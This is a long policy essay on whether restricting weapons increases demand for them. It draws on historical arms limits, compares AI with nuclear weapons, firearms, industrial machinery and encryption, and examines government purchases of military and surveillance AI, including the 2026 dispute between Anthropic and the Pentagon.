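Demand for the restricted weapon rose in four of the table's 14 rows. The restriction plausibly contributed in only one of them, the Soviet biological programme, and even there its effect was probably small. Restrictions much more often moved demand elsewhere. The strong form of the claim, that restrictions usually increase demand for the weapons they restrict, therefore looks wrong. The table is not a random sample, because it leaves out limits that governments discussed and dropped, as well as most export controls. But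 if the strong form were true, there should be more than one possible example among the best-known restrictions of the past century.

### Which conditions seem to matter

Lamberth and Scharre think states want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Whether the limit works depends on how clear it is, whether armies can keep to it, whether others can detect violations, and how many countries have to agree.

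| Limit | Military value of what states gave up | Line | Countries that had to agree | Could others see violations? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Clear | Many | Only in use | Yes |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Fairly low | Clear | Many | Inspections | Mostly |
| Nuclear weapons (NPT) | High | Clear | Many | Inspections | Mostly |
| Antipersonnel mines | Depends on the neighbours | Clear | Many | Mostly in use | Mostly, until 2025 |
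| INF missiles | Medium | Clear | Two | Inspections until 2001, then satellites | For over 20 years |
| New START | Low | Complicated | Two | Inspections until 2020 | Yes, until it expired |
| Bombing of cities | Seemed high | Blurred | A few | At once | No |
| Submarine attacks | High | Clear | A few | At once | No |

Lamberth and Scharre developed the conditions from these same cases, so any fit is only weak evidence for them, and the cases that don't fit are more useful.

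CNAS cites two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both consider a weapon's effectiveness the most important factor in whether restraint holds. New START is consistent with that view, even though nuclear missiles are among the most valuable weapons. It let the United States and Russia keep 1,550 deployed warheads each, and one more is worth very little to a country that already has that many. The NPT is an exception, because most countries agreed under it to give up the most powerful weapon ever made, and most have complied. As earlier sections described, many of them had an ally's protection or feared sanctions, so the treaty wasn't the only reason they complied.

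A weapon's value also depends on how threatened a state feels. In 2025, Finland and Norway reached opposite conclusions about the same mines and the same treaty. Henry VIII restricted gun ownership to richer Englishmen in 1523 and lifted the restriction in 1543, when he went to war with France. Japan's military rulers, the shoguns, let guns almost disappear for about 250 years, which they could do because no foreign power seriously threatened the country until American warships arrived in 1853. Perceived threat should be a separate item on the list because it can change much faster than the weapon does, and it explains the mine withdrawals better than any other item.

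Being able to see violations mattered less than one might expect. The rules against bombing cities and sinking ships failed even though violations were immediately obvious. The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections. Seeing a violation helps if a state can respond in a way that makes the violator stop, but when Britain bombed Berlin in 1940 in response to the bombing of London, it escalated the bombing. Inspections seem to matter most for weapons that a state badly wants and can easily hide.

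A clear line wasn't enough either. The submarine rule was clear, but submarines couldn't follow it and survive. New START ran to hundreds of pages, yet it held. Lamberth and Scharre say this was because it had only two parties and applied in peacetime. Most of the successful limits have never been tested by a war between the countries that agreed to them. The ban on gas held through the Second World War, which makes it more impressive than a treaty that held for decades of peace. Thomas Schelling argued that it survived because "no gas" was so simple that enemies could settle on it without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about where and how much.

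The American and Russian treaties were easier to negotiate because they had only two parties, but that probably also made them end sooner. Once China became a serious missile power, the United States had less reason to accept limits that China didn't share. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and has lasted longer than New START did, so a treaty with many parties can last when few of them want the weapon.

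Horror is the hardest condition to test, because people tend to find a weapon more horrible once a treaty has banned it. A rule from 1899 forbids soldiers to use expanding bullets, but many police forces prefer them, partly because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander. Police may also use tear gas on a crowd, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The injuries are the same in both settings, so horror alone does not explain these bans.

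## How far AI resembles weapons that have been controlled

The record of past restrictions bears on AI only by analogy, and the analogy is good only if AI shares the features that made those restrictions work or fail. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI may both be very powerful, for example, but that similarity doesn't show that export controls would work on AI. Export controls slowed the spread of the bomb because enriched uranium is hard to make.

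### Nuclear weapons

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). His reasons, according to The American Bazaar, are that he expects future AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", perhaps 100 million of them under one government's control, and that he thinks the United States is many years ahead of China in making chips. His comparison therefore depends on two claims, that the technology is decisive and that the buyer can't soon make it at home.

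The point about supply is sound, but chips are an input to weapons, so they are closer to enriched uranium than to a bomb. Uranium is still much easier to control than chips. It has two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the reactors and fuel plants and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. The same chips can train a medical model one week and a targeting model the next, so a supplier who wants to allow only medical use has to watch what the customer does with them.

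The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects to how Amodei describes the buyer. It argues that how a government treats its own people doesn't show whether that government threatens other countries, and that the important question is whether China is aggressive.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby draws nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. He points out that the United States had a nuclear monopoly when it dropped the only atomic bombs ever used in war, and suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising. But the monopoly lasted until August 1949, and the United States dropped no atomic bombs on anyone in the last four years of it, so fear of retaliation can't have been the only restraint. Nuclear deterrence also relies on each side knowing that the other could strike back after an attack, and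 nobody knows yet whether AI would give a country that ability.

Ben Thompson took Amodei's comparison literally in the Stratechery essay that also discussed Taiwan. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Thompson argued that law between countries depends on who can enforce it, and that nuclear weapons limit even the United States, which can bomb Iran but not North Korea. In his view, if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, a company that controls it has a power base that could rival the American military. He concluded that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. He admitted that current models are nowhere near this powerful, so his argument is about where the technology is heading.

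In a 2024 interview, replayed in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said it felt "a little bit wrong" for the power of AI to end up in private hands. Derek Thompson, a journalist, later asked Anthropic's Jack Clark why the company applied the nuclear comparison to almost everything except private ownership. Clark gave an example of shared work, in which Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration together tested its models' knowledge of nuclear technology.

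*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, from the venture capital firm a16z, imagines a company that sells atomic bombs with a kill switch, and notes that no private corporation developed the real ones. The closest historical case is probably DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for the US government during the Second World War. DuPont did set terms, taking a fee of one dollar, having the government cover its risks, and leaving the business in 1946. But it claimed no say over how the military used the plutonium, and a law passed in 1946 gave the government ownership of all such material. This supports Thompson's prediction about nuclear weapons, though the government acted through a law covering the whole industry rather than by attacking one firm.

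The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) argues that a government that really feared private nuclear weapons would act on every AI company, ask Congress for new laws, guard against theft of the designs and try to keep researchers on its side. In 2026 the Pentagon instead punished one firm and offered its competitors looser terms. This is a good reason to doubt Thompson's explanation of what the Pentagon did, but a weak reason to doubt his forecast. Wiblin says he partly agrees with the general argument.

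Wiblin also accuses Thompson of moving from predicting that the powerful will act this way to telling everyone else to accept it. Thompson has since told The a16z Show that his essay was "not a normative article" and that he wished he had said so. In the essay, however, he does state that he prefers control by the government to control by Amodei.

Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI action plan, called the nuclear comparison "quite poor" on the podcast EconTalk (2026), although he thought the government had a fair point about contract terms. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of another interview, gives his reasons. State control worked for nuclear weapons, but nuclear energy developed less well under it. Unlike a bomb, very advanced AI would also be useful to ordinary people every day, and Ball thinks state ownership of it would almost certainly end in tyranny.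 He would rather regulate AI companies roughly like banks.

In *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that the Pentagon was entitled to cancel the contract but not to try to ruin Anthropic. He expects the threat to make foreign governments trust American AI less and work harder to build their own. If so, coercing a supplier can have the same effect as an export ban. Ball joined OpenAI after making these arguments, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and took on classified Pentagon work during the dispute.

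### Firearms

The economics blogger Noah Smith accepts Thompson's argument and extends it from AI companies to their customers. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that a state can't govern if a private group can defeat its army, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working guns. Anyone can use an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, without a licence, but Smith thinks agents will soon be more dangerous than any gun. His example is an angry teenager who tricks an agent into designing a lethal virus and ordering a sample from a laboratory.

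American law is a little looser than Smith says, because federal rules let a private owner register a working tank gun where the state allows it. This helps his case, since it shows that governments have options between free sale and a ban.

Smith himself raises the best objection, that people can also commit mass murder with cars. Governments let the public drive because treating cars like guns would wreck the economy, and AI agents may be just as useful. But he suspects that governments have left agents alone mainly because nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001. One of his readers added that model aeroplanes used to be a harmless hobby, but drones descended from them now destroy oil refineries.

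AI developers can keep more control over their products after a sale than gunmakers can. A rifle works without its maker's help, but most people use the strongest AI models over the internet, on the developer's computers. The developer can therefore refuse a request, record it or close the account. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a gun-rights newsletter, complains that Anthropic's Fable model was out of open access for 20 days. No government could recall every rifle of one make for three weeks. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies of it.

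Smith's teenager still needs a laboratory to make the virus. A government could require laboratories to check their orders, which would restrict the dangerous step without licensing everyone who uses AI.

Supporters of gun rights use the same comparison to argue against control. Open Source Defense holds that dangerous technology should be in many hands and that its good uses will solve the problems caused by its bad ones. Ben Thompson similarly argues that the best defence against AI will be AI, and that open models are therefore safer. The popular version of this argument is that control disarms only law-abiding people, because criminals ignore it. It claims both that criminals will keep the weapon and that other people need it to protect themselves.

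An example shows how the two claims interact. Suppose 100 attackers each use an AI tool against a different target, and the same tool would protect 80 per cent of the targets if they used it for defence. Without a ban, 20 attacks succeed. If every target obeys a ban, none has protection, and every attacker who keeps the tool succeeds. The ban helps only if fewer than 20 attackers keep the tool. If the tool would protect only 10 per cent of targets, the ban helps as long as fewer than 90 attackers keep the tool.

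Software security is probably closer to the first case, because a defender can use a model to find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them. Defending against a new virus is closer to the second, because even a well-designed vaccine takes months to test and produce. The slogan about disarming the law-abiding is therefore much more persuasive for hacking than for biological weapons.

Most guns that American criminals use were first sold lawfully, so limiting lawful sales eventually limits criminals too. This weakens the other claim, that criminals will keep the weapon, in the case of guns. Criminals also get open-weight models that were published lawfully. A restriction that applies before a developer publishes a model can keep it from criminals and law-abiding people alike, while one that applies afterwards mostly affects people who obey the law.

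### Industrialisation

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel gives two reasons why he thinks the nuclear comparison is terrible. First, a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed the whole economy. Second, several companies can build leading models, so a government that dislikes one company's terms can go to another. He agrees that if a single company gained an insurmountable lead and could build robot armies, it would be unacceptable for that company to be private. His disagreement with Ben Thompson is therefore largely about how many companies will have the technology.

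Patel argues that when industrialisation led to chemical weapons, bombers and the atomic bomb, free societies banned or regulated particular weapons and uses rather than letting the government seize any factory it wanted. He wants the same for AI, with laws against harmful acts such as cyberattacks and limits on what governments may do with it. He fears that a general AI regulator with powers over vaguely defined "catastrophic risk" would give a future despot an ideal tool for controlling people.

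His history leaves out how extensively some of those restrictions had to regulate civilian industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention worked better than the 1925 ban on using gas, but it limits trade in some chemicals and subjects civilian factories to inspection. Regulating a harmful use can therefore require controlling its inputs, especially if people can prepare for that use in secret.

Waiting for harmful uses to become clear is also dangerous. Governments agreed on the 1925 ban only after the gas attacks of the First World War. Amodei describes the danger of legislating too early. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks from AI would take, so a law written then could easily have missed them. Patel's approach handles this second problem well, but it could be too slow if the first serious misuse does enormous damage.

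Industrialisation also provides an early example of supply denial. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers from 1718 to 1824 and the export of textile machinery from 1774 to 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs and sailed to the United States in 1789. Within about a year he had machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Americans wanted the machines because cotton was profitable. The ban probably didn't increase that demand, but it gave them a reason to recruit people like Slater instead of ordering machines from Britain.

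AI researchers can take ideas abroad in much the same way, but nobody could reproduce a modern chip factory from memory, because it depends on machines that only a few companies in the world know how to make.

### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and anyone exporting it needed a licence like those for weapons. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could easily export only weak versions, usually with keys 40 bits long. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to search. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days using about 120 workstations.

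Strong encryption spread abroad despite the controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters exported the code on paper and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. Two programmers in Australia wrote their own encryption library, which grew into OpenSSL and came to protect a large share of the world's websites. By 1999, a survey by George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

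President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list at the end of 1996. In January 2000 his administration let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a technical review. American software firms had complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed strong encryption. In 1998 campaigners had built a machine for under $250,000 that broke the government's own 56-bit standard in less than three days. The courts added some pressure in 1999, when a federal appeals panel found that the controls on source code violated free speech, although the full court then agreed to rehear the case.

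A reader commenting on the Open Source Defense newsletter argues that encryption's supporters won more because encryption was impossible to stop than because of legal arguments. That seems right about free software, but the export controls did bind large companies, and some of them sold the weak version to everyone because making one product was simpler. Some of the weakened software outlived the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick about a third of encrypted websites into using the old export-strength keys.

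Everyday use of encryption spread slowly after the controls ended. In late 2015, only about 40 per cent of the pages Firefox users loaded were encrypted, and the share passed 80 per cent around 2020. Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in 2013, and a service that gave websites free security certificates, probably contributed more to this rise than the rule change of 2000.

The export controls on encryption seem to have moved demand from American suppliers to foreign ones. There is less evidence that they increased total demand, since the growth of the internet would have done that anyway. The comparison with AI is close for software that people can copy and run at home, but poor for the most advanced models, because a couple of programmers with a textbook could write good encryption, while training a leading AI model takes a huge number of scarce chips. Encryption also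 mostly protects its users, whereas a leaked AI model might be able to plan an attack.

### Which features affect demand?

Five features seem to affect whether restricting a technology increases demand for it. If rivals can't see who has it, they have more reason to fear cheating. Scarce inputs slow domestic production. Easy copying makes the technology easier to acquire before a ban. If it has high civilian value, businesses will pay for a substitute even if the army doesn't. Fast improvement makes early stockpiles obsolete, but also fixed technical limits.

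| Technology | Can outsiders see who has it? | Scarce inputs | Ease of copying | Civilian value | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fuel plants, often; single bombs, rarely | Yes | Very hard | None for bombs, high for reactors | Slow |
| Firearms | Rarely | No | Moderate | Some | Slow |
| Early textile machinery | Usually | Skilled workers | Took years | Very high | Moderate |
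| Encryption software | No | No | Trivial | Very high | Slow |
| AI chips | Large data centres, usually; single chips, no | Yes | Very hard | Very high | Fast |
| Unpublished frontier models | Rarely | Yes | Hard to build, easy to copy if stolen | Very high | Very fast |
| Small published models | No | No | Trivial | High | Fast |
| Autonomous drones | The drone, sometimes; its autonomy, no | Some parts | Software easy, hardware moderate | High for parts | Fast |

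No older technology matches AI on every feature, and the four kinds of AI technology differ from each other about as much as guns differ from nuclear weapons.

AI chips most closely resemble nuclear materials, because few companies can make them and a buyer who loses access can't replace them quickly. But AI chips are much harder to track, because chipmakers sell millions of them a year, while the world has only about 440 nuclear power reactors. Restricting chips is likely to increase investment in substitutes, because they have so much civilian value, but still leave the buyer short of chips for years, as it has in China. Stockpiling helps only temporarily. If the best chips double in performance every two years, a chip bought today will have a quarter of the performance of the best new one in four years.

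Companies can keep frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, on their own computers and withdraw access, which makes these models easier to restrict than guns. But a thief who copies a model's file gets the result of the training without paying for it, though he still needs powerful chips to run it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced unpublished models and exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

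Patel estimates that open models match the leading ones after about a year, and that the cost of using a given level of ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 million today would cost $10,000 in three years, so restricting a frontier model would only briefly delay wider access to its abilities. A government that is refused by one company can also switch to a competitor immediately, so a single supplier's terms are more likely to shift demand to other suppliers than to reduce it.

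A frontier model may also refuse some uses. Trump administration officials told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that a company that sells the army a tank doesn't get to say what the army shoots. Klein pointed out that a tank doesn't refuse orders, while Anthropic's Claude turns down requests it judges harmful. Some other products have built-in limits too. Many civilian GPS receivers stop working above a certain height and speed so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. But an army can learn exactly when a receiver will stop working, and it can't be nearly as sure when a model will refuse. That uncertainty could make governments want models they have trained themselves, even if no law restricts the commercial ones.

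Small published models resemble encryption, and a threatened ban on them would probably set off a rush to download them. In the earlier example of a weapon that costs 40 and is worth 100, a buyer with only a 10 per cent chance of needing it never gains by buying before a ban. If a copy costs 1 instead, buying early pays once the chance of a ban exceeds 9 per cent. Downloading a free model costs even less, so almost anyone who might want one would have a reason to take a copy. People would also keep their copies, because no government could find them all. The copies would lose some value as newer models appeared, but they would still work.

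A small autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software. A government therefore has little reason to stock up on autonomous drones before a ban, because it can buy the legal kind and add the software later. Its rivals have a lot to fear from cheating, because an army with 100,000 permitted drones could convert them with an update if they already carried the right sensors and processors. Breaking the ban this way could take days, whereas a nuclear programme takes months or years. Crewless warships and fighter aircraft are easier to limit because they take years to build and governments can count them by satellite, though satellite images don't show whether a person has to approve each attack.

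## Governments as buyers of military and surveillance AI

Governments are already buying military and surveillance AI in large quantities, even without a ban that might increase demand. Judging the effect of a later ban requires knowing how fast demand was growing before it, and why. Governments are also unusual customers because a state that buys drones or chatbots also regulates the companies that sell them, and can punish a company that refuses to sell.

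### A customer that makes the rules

A government can shape a technology simply by announcing what it will pay for. In November 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cut the department's list of critical technologies from 14 to six, one of which is applied AI. ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael’s 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026) describes how the department now uses the list to direct its spending, staffing and contracts. Michael told Congress in May 2026 that a Pentagon lending office had made more than $2 billion in loans and conditional commitments over the previous year. Start-ups looking for investors have a good reason to present their products as part of one of the six areas.

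Governments also influence what companies build by setting conditions on what they buy. In July 2025 Congress provided about $6 billion for border technology but barred the border agency from spending it on surveillance towers that couldn't work autonomously. Companies whose towers needed an agent to watch the screen had to change their product or lose those sales.

Governments also hold data that companies can't get elsewhere. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of battlefield video from drone crews, which developers could use to train AI to recognise targets. A government that shares such data with one company but not another can influence which has the better product as much as it would by placing a large order.

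Suppliers also influence the governments that buy from them. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set up Project Meridian to advise on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies sell to the Pentagon. Watchdog groups sued over its secrecy, and a judge called its activities "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The contractor running the project says contributing ideas to it gives companies no advantage in winning orders. Still, if its advice leads to more spending on drones, lobbying may account for some of the increase.

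### American spending on autonomous systems

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees the Pentagon's drone development, received $225.9 million for the 2026 budget year. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for the group, about 237 times as much.

That comparison greatly exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the larger figure brings together all the department's unmanned efforts for the first time, including training and maintenance. The 2026 figure was also low, since the Pentagon requested $500 million for 2025 for the group's predecessor, the Replicator drone initiative. A fairer baseline is the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomy across the department in 2026, which makes the 2027 request a fourfold increase.

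Even that may be too high, because the group would have up to five years to spend the money. Spread evenly, $53.6 billion is $10.7 billion a year, which is less than the 2026 request. But the Pentagon wants to do more of the buying in the early years and could shorten the period to two years, so annual spending would probably rise a lot at first.

Less than a third of the Pentagon's $53.6 billion request is for buying unmanned systems. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for that, $14.4 billion for defences against other people's drones, $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack, and $8.8 billion for institutions, staff and software that lets machines work together. Oliverio treats the request as separate from the roughly $50 billion that Hegseth asked for in October. But the Pentagon's budget documents put the $53.6 billion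 in the same special bill that Hegseth was promoting, so the two figures probably refer to the same money.

| Money for drones and autonomy | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2026 | $225.9 million | Granted |
| Drone programme, 2027 request | $53.6 billion | In a special bill that had stalled |
| Senate committee's addition for the group, 2027 | $3 billion | The full Senate hadn't voted |
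| Senate committee's money for a counter-drone task force, 2027 | $2 billion | The full Senate hadn't voted |

Congress had granted none of the new money. A temporary measure was funding the department until 11 December. Such measures normally hold spending near the previous year's level and rule out new programmes. In mid-November John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it an "open question" whether his party could pass the special bill, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. A few days later Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat whose party was about to take control of Congress, said the bill was "dead", as reported in VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons*.

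Congress mostly disagreed about how to fund the increase and how large it should be. The Senate committee's bill, which MeriTalk describes, would provide $3 billion, about 13 times what the group received for 2026. House members who called the special bill "risky and uncoordinated" wanted to pay for regular purchases through the annual budget instead.

Budget requests are weak evidence of demand because a department gives up little by asking. Officials' statements about what they would give up are stronger evidence. In June Michael said that if the special bill failed, the Pentagon would consider buying fewer expensive traditional weapons to protect its purchases of cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). He had a reason to alarm senators who like traditional weapons, but the department would probably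 make at least some of those cuts.

The Pentagon also wants a new organisation to buy drones. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to both buy and use them, and which he hopes to establish by 1 October 2027. Its start-up money depends on the same special bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). In early December a memo set a target of early January for naming its first commander, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts in Congress about the command. If it survives, a four-star officer will be responsible for seeking autonomous weapons. No officer had that role for blinding lasers, which is partly why they were easy to ban.

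### China, Russia, Ukraine and Europe

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what China spends on military AI. The official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan (around $250 billion), and the public version has no line for AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, based on 343 AI contracts it published over eight months of 2020. The centre later found 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. The two counts are not a reliable measure of growth, because the searches covered different sources and periods, and neither could include secret contracts.

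The usual measure of Russian and Ukrainian purchases is the number of drones. President Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million in 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million small attack drones that year and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025 for over 110 billion hryvnia, or roughly $600 each. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate. Human pilots fly most of these drones, so the figures don't measure demand for AI.

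European governments publish more about their spending but define it differently. In its June 2025 defence review, Britain promised about £4 billion over several years for drones and autonomous systems. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved the first large orders, worth over €500 million, for attack drones from the start-ups Helsing and Stark.

Comparing these sums in dollars can be very misleading. The $16.9 billion in the American request would buy far fewer drones than it would at Ukraine's price (more than 28 million), because American drones cost more and the money would also pay for robot boats and larger aircraft. The evidence supports the claim that demand is rising in all these places, but it doesn't support ranking them by demand.

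The order in which governments reorganised their forces is better evidence that they respond to each other. Ukraine set up a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, Russia did the same in 2025, and Hegseth cited lessons from Ukraine when he announced his command in 2026. Russia and Ukraine are plainly in a drone arms race, as expected of countries at war, while the American response looks more like learning from their war.

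### The reasons officials give

If restrictions were driving demand, some of the officials buying these systems would probably mention them. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting. Michael has said "our adversaries are moving fast". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and says that American operations in 2026 showed how shallow munitions stocks were. Benjamin Jensen of the think tank CSIS told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones were destroying radars worth millions, and that a drone could hold a front line in place of a soldier.

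None of them mentions an expected ban on autonomous weapons. Hegseth did bring up restrictions in a July 2025 memo, where he blamed them for American units having too few drones and withdrew policies that he said had hindered production and limited access to the technology. By his account, the Pentagon's own rules had kept purchases down rather than increasing them. He was criticising the previous administration, so he may have exaggerated the rules' effect.

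Supply denial is the exception. Chinese leaders openly cite American controls as a reason to make their own chips (see the section on export controls). American law also bars the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones, so it buys from American manufacturers that charge more. In both cases, the restriction's effect on who makes the product is clearer than its effect on how much of it the military wants.

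The Pentagon is unlikely to fear a ban by treaty, since the United States opposes one and could refuse to sign it, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran are enough to explain its hurry. Officials' public reasons aren't always their real ones, though, and a planner who feared a future ban might keep quiet about it, since saying so would invite others to hurry too.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

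Surveillance is a useful comparison because the buyer is usually worried about its own population, not a foreign army. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the best research on government purchases of surveillance AI. They collected nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and picked out the ones for facial recognition. They then matched these with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, recorded in a database of news reports.

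Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition software in the quarter after unrest in their area. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which the software needs to work well.

To test whether the purchases reduced protest, the economists used the weather, because people protest more in some conditions than in others. Where a local government had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that usually encourages protest led to less of it than it did elsewhere. The economists acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. A government that buys cameras may also hire informers or censor the local internet, and either could have kept people at home.

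The companies also produced about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning a contract than before it. Some were probably growing fast already, which would exaggerate the contracts' effect, but they also produced more for commercial customers and became more likely to export.

Access to data seems to explain part of this. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared firms working for police departments with many cameras to firms working for departments with few. Both groups earned money from their contracts, but the first also received far more video to train on, and went on to develop substantially more commercial software. A police force can therefore unintentionally increase the supply of surveillance technology for everyone, including foreign governments.

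*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) examines 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 201 of the facial recognition deals and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American AI exports didn't show the same pattern. The data count deals without weighting them by size. A government facing unrest might also have bought from someone else if China hadn't been selling.

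These studies explain the growth of a large market for AI without any foreign rival or restriction, but they don't show what a restriction would have done. The United States put several leading Chinese surveillance companies on its export blacklist in October 2019, just as the procurement data end. Extending the data to 2025 would be among the more useful next steps for research, because it would show whether the police bought less once those companies had trouble getting American chips.

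### Surveillance buying in democracies

Democracies buy the same sort of technology, and recently they have been buying more. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that carries out deportations, hired the software company Palantir for $30 million to build a system for tracking and selecting people to deport. In July Congress gave ICE about $75 billion over several years. In September ICE signed a $3.75 million contract with Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs from the internet. ICE made these purchases because President Trump had promised mass deportations.

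ICE also provides a small test of restricting a surveillance buyer. In September 2024 it agreed to pay $2 million for spyware from an Israeli company, Paragon. Within weeks, the Biden White House paused the contract to check it against a 2023 order limiting the government's use of commercial spyware. The Trump administration lifted the pause at the end of August 2025, so the restriction delayed the purchase by almost a year. This is only one contract, and spyware isn't necessarily AI.

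Britain's interior ministry announced ten vans with live facial recognition in August 2025, and in January 2026 it said it would raise the number to 50. Between the two announcements, it opened a consultation on new legal rules for the technology. The ministry has little reason to rush purchases ahead of a restriction, because it is drafting the rules as well as paying for the vans, and it says it wants the police to use the vans more.

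The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats and missing people. The Act doesn't apply to military uses. Comparing two years of EU police contracts from before and after the ban with British ones would show whether EU forces bought less of the technology, bought it before the ban began, or switched to searching recorded video, which the Act allows under looser conditions.

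### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best-documented example of a supplier trying to restrict a military customer. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract. It ruled out the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

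In January 2026 a new Pentagon strategy called for contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of AI. Anthropic wouldn't drop its two limits. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to serve it. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

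On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said defence contractors could not do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work the same night. American and Israeli strikes on Iran began the next day.

Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic sued six days later in two courts. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the second covers the same risk from "any person", and this difference decided the results.

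On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider ban. On 27 August she made the block permanent. In her order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking out. Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that her ruling still leaves the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier.

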